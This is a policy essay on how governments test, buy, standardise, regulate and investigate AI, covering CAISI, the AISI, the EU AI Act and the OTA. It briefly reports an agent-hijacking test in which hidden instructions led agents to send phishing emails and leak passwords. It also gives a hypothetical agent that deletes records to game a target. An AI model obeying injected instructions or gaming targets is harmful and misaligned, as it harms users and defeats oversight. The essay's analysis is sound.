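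The failures in both cases were therefore mostly legal and managerial. Better technical staff could have exposed the errors sooner and perhaps made them harder to deny. A capable, obedient model might even have flagged the averaging, if it had inferred that officials wanted to recover real debts. But managers who ignored their own lawyers could have ignored a statistician or a model too. Expert advice would have needed formal backing, such as a rule that a scheme could not start until someone outside the programme had approved its error rates.

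### What can a central institute test?

Some questions about a model have the same answer whichever department buys it, and an AI institute is well placed to answer them once for all departments. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with GSA to help evaluate models on USAi, a shared platform where federal staff can try models before their agencies buy them (CAISI, 2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI's share of the work includes choosing and interpreting benchmarks and testing models by hand. The two bodies also plan to produce guidelines for testing before deployment and tools that agencies can use to measure performance afterwards. Neither body's announcement includes results that would show whether this work improves purchases.

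CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models give a better idea of what central testing can add. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. A department whose agent reads emails from the public would want to know this, and few departments could design the test themselves.

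NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Even a perfectly aligned model would do this if its developer wanted it to.

In May 2026 CAISI published a result that favoured a Chinese company, at least on price. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). In 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. Buyers might reasonably have doubted that CAISI would publish the newer result, because commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees it, had called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

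The same evaluation shows why buyers need independent tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. On a well-known public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

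Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, so those agencies could make little direct use of these results. The results are more useful to states, hospitals and private companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that such models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

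If they are right, a ban protects agencies better than testing does, though agencies would lose access to some cheap and capable models. Enforcing the ban would still take technical staff, because a buyer cannot judge a model's origin by the vendor's name. The American coding tool Cursor, for example, runs on a model built from one by China's Moonshot AI. GSA's clause makes contractors disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The government needs someone who can tell whether the disclosure is complete.

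### Central experts or departmental ones?

In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 British public bodies, 70% described skills as a barrier to using AI. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that about half of the civil service's digital and data posts advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also reported that 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date, and that 21 of the 72 riskiest had no money for repairs. Old systems make it harder to buy AI well, because an agency that cannot get its cases out of its database cannot easily test a tool on them.

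These shortages are a good reason to share experts. If 30 departments each spent £200,000 testing the same model for hijacking, they would spend £6 million on work that one team could do for £200,000. A central team also sees many vendors and can warn one department about a failure in another. And it has no stake in whether a particular programme succeeds, whereas a department's own analysts may work for the manager who promised the minister savings.

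But a central team does not know what happens to a flagged claim in the benefits office, or that the forms changed last spring. It also could not handle the volume of work. The IRS alone listed 225 uses of AI in December 2025. The American institute, now called CAISI, receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. If it spent its whole budget on the IRS, it would have about $44,000 for each use and nothing left for any other agency or for its work on weapons and cyber-attacks.

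Most of the expertise therefore belongs in the departments buying AI, which need it especially to specify tasks and monitor systems in use. A central purchasing body such as GSA is the natural place to write standard contract terms and lend specialists to small agencies. An AI institute can usefully test the models, but testing is a fairly small part of buying AI well, so the need for good procurement is a much stronger argument for hiring technical staff across government than for a large AI institute.

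A small agency that buys one AI system every five years has no reason to keep a full-time evaluator. It could borrow one to write the specification and run the first tests, but after the evaluator leaves, the agency still needs an employee who reads the monthly error figures and is allowed to switch the system off.

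## Why would a state measure AI and help set standards?

An agency that borrows an evaluator will ask much the same questions about a product as any other buyer. Suppose 400 hospitals are choosing software that reads X-rays. A sound test of the products would cost £2 million and save each hospital an average of £20,000 by helping it avoid a bad purchase. Together the hospitals would save £8 million, but no single hospital would spend £2 million to save £20,000.

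A testing company could pay for the work and sell the results, but it might not earn its money back, because doctors at the first few hospitals to buy the ranking can pass it on to colleagues elsewhere. Economists call something a public good if one more person can use it at no extra cost and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, class technical standards as public goods and argue that private firms supply too few of them because most of the benefit goes to other people.

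Sellers test their own products, but each has a reason to publish the flattering results. Suppose two products are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any one test. A seller that runs five independent tests has a 97% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.5⁵), and it can put that result in its brochure without printing a false figure.

Easy alignment would change little of this. An obedient model could help write the questions and mark the answers honestly, making a good test cheaper to produce. But its developer would still decide which results to show the hospitals.

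This is a reason to share the cost of a test, but not necessarily to have a government laboratory run it. The 400 hospitals could agree to pay £5,000 each, although each would be better off leaving the other 399 to pay. A government could also leave most of the work to a private firm, as CAISSI did when Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry test.

### From measurement to regulation

Measuring AI gives a government much less power over companies than regulating it does. NIST's work on encryption shows the steps between measuring and regulating. In 2001 NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

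| Activity | What it does | Example from encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Finds out how well something works | Comparing the speed and memory needs of candidate methods |
| Voluntary standard | Describes an agreed way to build or test something | AES, which private companies may use or ignore |
| Certification | Confirms that a product meets a standard | A certificate for an encryption product that has passed tests in an approved laboratory |
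| Regulation | Makes a requirement binding | The rule that federal agencies must use certified encryption |

A government can measure AI without setting standards, or set standards without enforcing them. For example, it could publish how often each AI product for reading X-rays misses a tumour, without setting a minimum accuracy or banning the worst product. But it can't sensibly skip measurement, because a rule that software must be "accurate" means little until people agree how to measure accuracy.

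### What makes a measurement good?

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to judge. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming skill, gives a model 500 real software problems and runs automatic checks on its repairs. OpenAI helped produce it in 2024 by having software developers screen the problems. In February 2026, the company published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

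That is at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about one in six. The true number could be higher, since the audit covered only about a quarter of the test, but the other problems probably have fewer such faults because models usually solved them. Mathematics tests have had similar trouble. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected its FrontierMath test in June 2026 and reported errors in 42% of the problems.

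OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. Testers can prevent this by keeping questions secret from developers. This is hard with a closed model, because sending questions to the company's computers reveals them to the company.

A good measurement is also repeatable, meaning that another team that gives the same model the same questions should get about the same score. So the first team has to record which version of the model it used, what tools and instructions the model had, and how many attempts it was allowed. AISI's hacking tests showed that better tools and instructions alone can raise a model's score, so two careful laboratories could publish very different scores for the same model.

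Finally, testers should state how uncertain a score is. Suppose model A answers 67% of 600 questions correctly and model B answers 64%. If the questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked, and the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 600) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −2.4 to +8.4 points, so B could easily be the better model. A three-point lead would be enough to establish the ranking only with about 1,900 questions or more.

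Testers can often compare the models more precisely without writing more questions, because both models answered the same ones. A got 18 more right than B. If they disagreed on only 60 questions, with A right on 39 and B right on 21, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and A's lead is probably real. If they disagreed on 240, with A right on 129 and B on 111, the standard error is about 2.6 points and the ranking is still uncertain. The two percentages alone don't show which case applies, so testers should publish the question-by-question comparison where secrecy allows.

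None of this arithmetic can fix an invalid test. If the answer key is wrong for 60 of the 600 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, no matter how many times the testers run the test.

### What NIST found about face recognition

NIST has tested face-recognition software for many years. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on the same photographs and publishes the results. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, used these tests to check whether accuracy differed between groups of people. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

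The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False positives were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than the middle-aged.

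How NIST measured these errors mattered as much as the number of photographs. Real systems normally use one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues point out that most academic studies had compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which hides differences in false positives. Suppose a border gate lets through one impostor in 10,000 when the impostor and the passport holder are both from Eastern Europe. If the rate were a hundred times higher for the worst-affected group, the gate would let through one in 100, and a test that adjusted the threshold for each group would miss this.

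Some developers' algorithms for searching large databases were highly accurate and had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on how developers build the software. A police force could use these results to avoid the worst products, although Grother and colleagues still advised owners of these systems to test their algorithm on their own photographs.

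The vendors' response is less clear. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* publicised the best results, citing six suppliers with undetectable differences between demographic groups as evidence that bias was not inherent in the technology. In June 2020 IBM said it would leave the general face-recognition business, and Amazon barred police from using its software for a year. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not until a national law governed its use. But these announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and Amazon had not submitted its algorithm to NIST's 2019 test. Bad public scores give vendors a reason to improve their software and resubmit it to NIST, but the 2019 results cannot show how many retrained their software in response.

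### What was the encryption standard worth?

By the 1990s, computers were getting fast enough to guess the keys of the American government's 1977 encryption standard. NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose a successor. It accepted 15 candidates, asked everyone to try to break them, and narrowed them to five before choosing a design by two Belgians. Anyone could use the winning design without paying royalties.

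NIST later commissioned a study of the economic return on AES. Leech and colleagues asked organisations what they would have spent or lost between 1996 and 2017 if AES had never existed. They received 169 responses, of which 74 had enough detail to estimate benefits directly. They extrapolated to the other 95 respondents, and from those to seven sectors of the American economy.

| Organisations covered | Benefits | NIST's costs | Benefits per dollar of cost |
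|---|---|---|---|
| 74 respondents (valued in 1996) | $875 million | $31 million | $29 |
| 169 respondents (valued in 2017) | $8.9 billion | $127 million | $70 |
| Seven sectors (valued in 2017) | $251 billion | $127 million | $1,976 |

NIST's costs look higher in the last two rows only because the study added 7% interest a year up to 2017.

The largest figure, $251 billion, deserves little weight. About half of it comes from health care, where the survey had 13 respondents. They employed about 90,000 of the sector's 20 million workers, so the study multiplied their benefits by about 224. This assumes that organisations that didn't respond gained as much per employee as those that did. Many invitations went to companies with certified encryption products and to members of security associations, who may have gained more than most.

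All three figures also depend on assumptions about what would have happened without NIST. Leech and colleagues assumed that competing methods would have split the market until about 2005, and that some of the resulting complexity would have lasted longer. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubts that the benefits reached billions, because he thinks cryptographers would have produced other methods that people would have adopted. He still agrees that the benefits of a trusted common standard exceed its cost by orders of magnitude.

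Some of the study's choices lowered its estimate. It assumed that each organisation would have had to support only one extra encryption method, and it left out benefits that respondents mentioned but could not quantify. But it also understated costs by counting only NIST's. The National Security Agency alone may have spent 13 person-years on analysis, and many outside cryptographers gave their time.

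Even the smallest ratio, 28.6, allows for large errors of this kind. If 96% of the 74 respondents' estimated benefits would have arisen without NIST, the remaining 4% would still slightly exceed its costs (28.6 × 0.04 ≈ 1.1). But those benefits came from the standard, the certification programme and the work around them together, so a government that only published an AI standard should not expect the same return.

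AI tests also go out of date much faster than encryption standards, which can last for decades if nobody breaks them. A test stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right, so a state that measures AI has to keep paying for new questions.

### NIST's new AI tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies a similar approach to many more kinds of AI. An organisation can give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on it. NIST (2026) plans to keep the data secret and publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. A laboratory with thousands of unpublished images could learn which model analyses them best without running its own competition.

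NIST's testbed programme is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model, so it couldn't yet rank models. The first tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and all three use models that analyse images, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). NIST hopes to add hundreds of tests eventually, but the pace will depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

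NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that the results are not endorsements. Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad score can stay out. The programme could address two faults that the coding audit found, because secret questions make memorising harder and outside scientists who know their own data may notice a wrong answer key. Only one model has been tested, which is too few to show whether the programme does this better than a university could.

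### Standards for agents and delays in Europe

Even well-aligned AI agents need standards, so that other organisations can check whom they act for and what they are authorised to do. Suppose a woman's AI agent asks her bank to pay a builder £3,000. Even if the agent is perfectly obedient, the bank has to know that it belongs to her, that she authorised the payment and that nobody has altered the request. If every bank and every developer has its own way of proving this, 20 banks and 10 developers need 200 separate connections, one for each pairing of a bank with a developer. With a common method, each of the 30 companies only has to support that method.

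The American institute, then called CAISI, started work on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to help industry write voluntary standards, remove barriers to shared protocols (rules by which agents exchange messages) and research how agents can prove their identity. The institute also develops security tests that customers could use to compare products. However, one stated aim is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so a foreign company might wonder whether the standards would be fair to its products.

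Congress may give NIST more work of this kind. In October 2026, two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST agree with industry on a definition of "distillation attacks", in which outsiders extract valuable abilities from a company's model. Without a shared definition, two companies could each claim to block 99% of these attacks while counting different things as attacks. MeriTalk reports that NIST would also develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them.

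Europe has tied its standards much more closely to law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish the first set by April 2025 but missed the deadline. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were not ready. Most of those rules had been due to take effect in August 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

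More technical staff could help standards committees draft faster, but some of the delay comes from the need for many countries and companies to agree. In Europe, slow agreement on standards helped postpone legal protections by more than a year, which is more serious than the nuisance of a late voluntary standard.

### Would others do this anyway?

Universities, companies and independent groups already build most of the well-known AI tests. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath and reviews other people's benchmarks, and OpenAI, which sells its own models, exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Volunteer engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force have written many of the standards the internet runs on. Because these groups have achieved so much without a government agency, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) goes too far in arguing that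 only such an agency has the power and authority to bring together everyone needed.

The face-recognition tests are a better argument for state testing. A university could have written the software to compare 189 algorithms, but it would have struggled to get millions of mugshots, visa photographs and border pictures. Governments also hold tax records, medical scans and benefit claims that they may be unable to share with outsiders. The state has no such advantage in testing general mathematics or programming, where another public benchmark would add little.

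Independence from AI companies is a weaker advantage for a state than it appears, because governments have interests too. Private testers can come to depend on the companies they measure. OpenAI, for example, paid Epoch AI to write the original FrontierMath questions and had access to most of them. But in 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had weakened a random number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST later withdrew the standard. People had better grounds to trust AES because cryptographers everywhere could examine its design and try to break it. An AI test with secret questions can't be as open, but NIST could let outside reviewers inspect a sample of the questions and could publish old ones when it replaces them.

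Another objection is that an early standard can freeze a technology or protect the companies that already dominate it. The history of encryption partly supports this. Leech and colleagues found that, on average, private organisations began adopting AES in their data centres in 2010 and finished in 2014, more than a decade after NIST published it. High switching costs explain part of the delay. Certifying a product typically cost $50,000 to $100,000, a small expense for Microsoft but a serious one for a company with ten employees.

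NIST reduced these dangers by choosing the winner in an open contest and making the method free to use. It also had about 20 years of experience with the previous standard, so people knew fairly well what a good replacement had to do. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. It would be safer for governments to start with standards for reporting test results and proving an agent's identity, and to let developers change how the agents work, because a bad design standard could remain in thousands of products for years, while a bad reporting rule would be fairly easy to replace.

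## What do lawmakers and regulators gain from technical staff?

Lawmakers and regulators make many technical choices when they regulate AI. A mistake in any of them can produce a rule that covers the wrong companies or costs more than the harm it prevents, and these mistakes are harder to undo once they are part of a law.

A legislature that wants developers to check whether their models could help criminals break into hospital networks has to define which systems the law covers. A definition that mentions only chatbots will miss an agent that works without any conversation, and one that covers every system that writes code will include the autocomplete in a student's text editor. The law also needs a threshold, so that a two-person company doesn't have the same duties as OpenAI, and it needs a test. If the test is a fixed set of hacking problems, every new model may solve them all within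 a year or two.

A regulator has to judge what companies send in. If a developer reports that its model failed to hack into a simulated hospital network, a lawyer can confirm that the developer has answered the regulator's question, but an engineer would ask how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on.

Lawmakers and regulators also need staff who can notice when a rule is no longer useful or was never needed, which matters most if alignment is easy. Suppose a law requires £2 million of tests for hidden aims on every new frontier model, and developers release 30 such models a year. If alignment is easy and the tests change no decisions, the law costs £60 million a year and prevents no harm. Ten specialists at £150,000 each would cost £1.5 million a year, so getting the law repealed one year sooner would save enough to pay for the team for 40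 years.

Companies would tell lawmakers for free that the law was pointless. But they might say so whether or not it was true, so lawmakers could reasonably ignore them even when they were right. Advisers who gain nothing from repeal are easier to believe, provided they have not come to depend on the industry. Lawmakers could also make the law expire after three years unless renewed, but they would still need advice on whether to renew it.

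### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Lawmakers wanted to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Capability is hard to measure, so they used computing power as a stand-in. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

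This was a sensible choice at the time. Models trained with more compute were usually better, and a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from.

Compute became a worse guide to capability as training methods improved. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, but according to Brookings, its capabilities were comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

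Developers also changed how they used compute. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. From around September 2024, new methods of teaching models to reason made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

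A tenfold cut in pre-training compute can move a model below the threshold. If an older model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 0.05 × 10²⁵ for post-training, its total is about five times the threshold. A newer model with a tenth of the pre-training and the same post-training uses 0.55 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half the threshold. Although the two models perform equally well, the Act presumes a systemic risk only from the older one.

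GPT-5 is the best-known example of this change. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept making each generation about 100 times larger. GPT-5 may still have been above the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 had probably passed in 2023. But ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order. The mismatch may not last, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

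Training compute is also hard to define. The Act's introductory text counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but not the compute a model uses for reasoning after its release. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. The answer could determine whether the small model crosses the threshold.

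The threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run in one year uses only a twenty-fifth of the compute of the largest run two years later. A company could therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP with a model far behind the leading ones, and take on duties that lawmakers meant for the leading developers. If alignment is easy, any work the company does to assess the risk of losing control of that model is wasted.

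The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

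Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt some companies that are far behind, but the present threshold already misses some efficient models, and a higher one would miss more. Test scores would measure capability more directly, but tests go out of date, and a developer could train a model to score just below the limit. The best option is probably to keep compute as an early warning and use tests to make the final decision, which would take more skilled staff than checking a single number.

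### Who enforces the AI Act?

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before August the Commission relied on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the risks of Claude Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice.

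The AI Office has far more legal power than Britain's AISI but fewer technical staff than AISI, which has more than 100. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. Press reports in July put the unit at 36 or 37 people. The unit had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

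AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. Its members advise on which models pose a systemic risk and how to evaluate them. They can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which allows the Office to start an evaluation. The Office can appoint panel members to carry it out. The panel should have started work in August 2025, but the Commission was still seeking applicants that month, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The Commission appointed the members in June 2026,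 and they first met shortly before or just as enforcement began.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Judging the answer to that last question takes someone who understands how companies monitor their models, even though a good lawyer could write the question.

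The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those talks fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as compute use. That request is sound even if every model is aligned, because a company can still understate its compute to avoid the extra duties.

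With so few staff, the Office would do best to focus on the handful of companies with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI recommends in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Easy alignment would not reduce its work much, because only one of the systemic risks the Commission lists, loss of control, depends mainly on misalignment. The others are chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

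### The Office of Technology Assessment

Legislators need their own experts because the executive's experts often work for the people whose plans the legislature is judging. In 1963, US Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as a source of independent advice.

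Advising a legislature doesn't require a large testing institute, provided the advisers can get other people's test results. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 publications, although the law barred it from running laboratories. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. From 1985 the law capped OTA's staff at 143 employees, though it also used many contractors. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Most of its studies began with a committee's request. OTA consulted outside experts and had them review its drafts, and its reports set out the options without recommending one.

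Critics who wanted to close OTA complained that its reports could take 18 months or more, so some appeared after Congress had voted. Many Republicans thought it favoured Democrats, who controlled the House from the time OTA opened until 1995. In 1995, when the new Republican majority was cutting budgets, the main argument for closure was that other bodies did the same work. Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, praised OTA's staff but said they could work elsewhere.

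The complaint about delay was fair, but the charge of duplication was weaker. The Congressional Research Service mostly gave quick answers to members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mostly examined existing programmes. OTA's neutrality may also have hurt it. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that the office was hard to defend because it supplied information rather than campaigning for policies. A proposal to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service, with 140 staff and $15 million a year, failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

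### What replaced it?

Congress at first asked the National Academies, a group of non-profit scientific bodies, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. In 2002 GAO began a small technology assessment programme, which had produced only 16 assessments by 2019. That year GAO opened a larger science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, about the size of OTA.

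Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that outside bodies had not filled the gap. He wrote that the National Academies usually recommend one course of action, when many members of Congress want to compare several, and that university research seldom arrives when Congress needs it. Congress also shrank the bodies that were supposed to take over. Between 1985 and the late 2010s it cut the Congressional Research Service by 29% and GAO by 41%, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). This is good evidence that Congress lost analysis, but nobody has shown which laws would have been better with it.

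Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, works on a smaller scale. It is best known for four-page briefings, many of them written by doctoral students on placements. A member of Parliament can read one before a debate, which answers the main complaint about OTA. But the briefings are too short for the detailed comparison of options that OTA offered. GAO's team can go deeper and draw on colleagues who already audit government programmes. For AI, a legislature probably needs quick briefings for most votes and a few longer studies for decisions such as where to set a compute threshold.

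### When politicians ignore the advice

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The following year the physicist Ashton Carter, later a secretary of defense, wrote a study of it for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). He concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. Supporters of the shield accused OTA of bias, and experts from the programme and the Los Alamos laboratory disputed the study's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director praised the study and advised him not to withdraw it.

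Reagan went ahead anyway, and by 1993 the government had spent roughly $30 billion on the programme without producing the shield he had described. Congress regularly gave him less than he asked for, and OTA's work may have helped the sceptics, but it did not stop the programme. The dispute also gave OTA's opponents an argument they were still using years later.

Another OTA study seems to have had more influence. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence that lie detectors worked for screening job applicants, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. Trade unions had also campaigned for the ban, so OTA was not solely responsible for it. The study also didn't challenge any president's favourite project. Technical advice probably has the most effect when lawmakers have not yet committed themselves, which is a reason to have advisers in place before a crisis.

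The US Congress is trying to organise its response to AI incidents. In November 2026, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When an AI system fails, caucus members plan to call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why. Calling contacts is quick and costs almost nothing, but it has the weakness Bartlett described in 1963, because the people who know most about a failed system often work for the company that built it.

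## Who should investigate AI accidents?

Obedient AI systems would still have accidents. An agent can do exactly what somebody asked and still cause harm if the request was careless or a technician connected the agent to the wrong system. Lawmakers need somebody independent of the company involved to find out what went wrong.

### Seven ways to lose the same records

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and one night the agent deletes 8,000 repair records. Any of these causes could explain it:

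| Cause | What happened | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | A manager told the agent to "clear" old records and meant that it should archive them | Clearer wording |
| Excessive permissions | The agent misread a date, and it could delete records although its job only required reading them | Read-only access |
| Misconfigured environment | Technicians thought they had connected the agent to a test copy of the database | A check of the connection before each test |
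| Software fault around the model | The agent asked to delete one record, and another program passed this on as a request to delete them all | A repair to that program |
| Interacting agents | One agent marked finished repairs "closed", and another deleted everything marked "closed" | A shared definition of "closed" |
| Deliberate misuse | An employee told the agent to destroy evidence of ignored complaints | Discipline, and a second person's approval for large deletions |
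| Misalignment | The agent knew its users wanted the records but deleted them to meet a target of no overdue repairs | Retraining or withdrawing the model |

Easy alignment would remove only misalignment from this list. The damage looks the same whatever the cause, but the remedies are very different. If technicians connected the agent to the wrong database, retraining the model would waste money. If the model is misaligned, it could still meet its target in some other harmful way after the connection was fixed. The cause also determines who else is in danger, since a wrong connection affects one housing association, but a misaligned model could do the same damage to every landlord that uses it.

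Accidents often have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups them into features of the system, such as its training data; circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads; and reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and information about the agent's tools.

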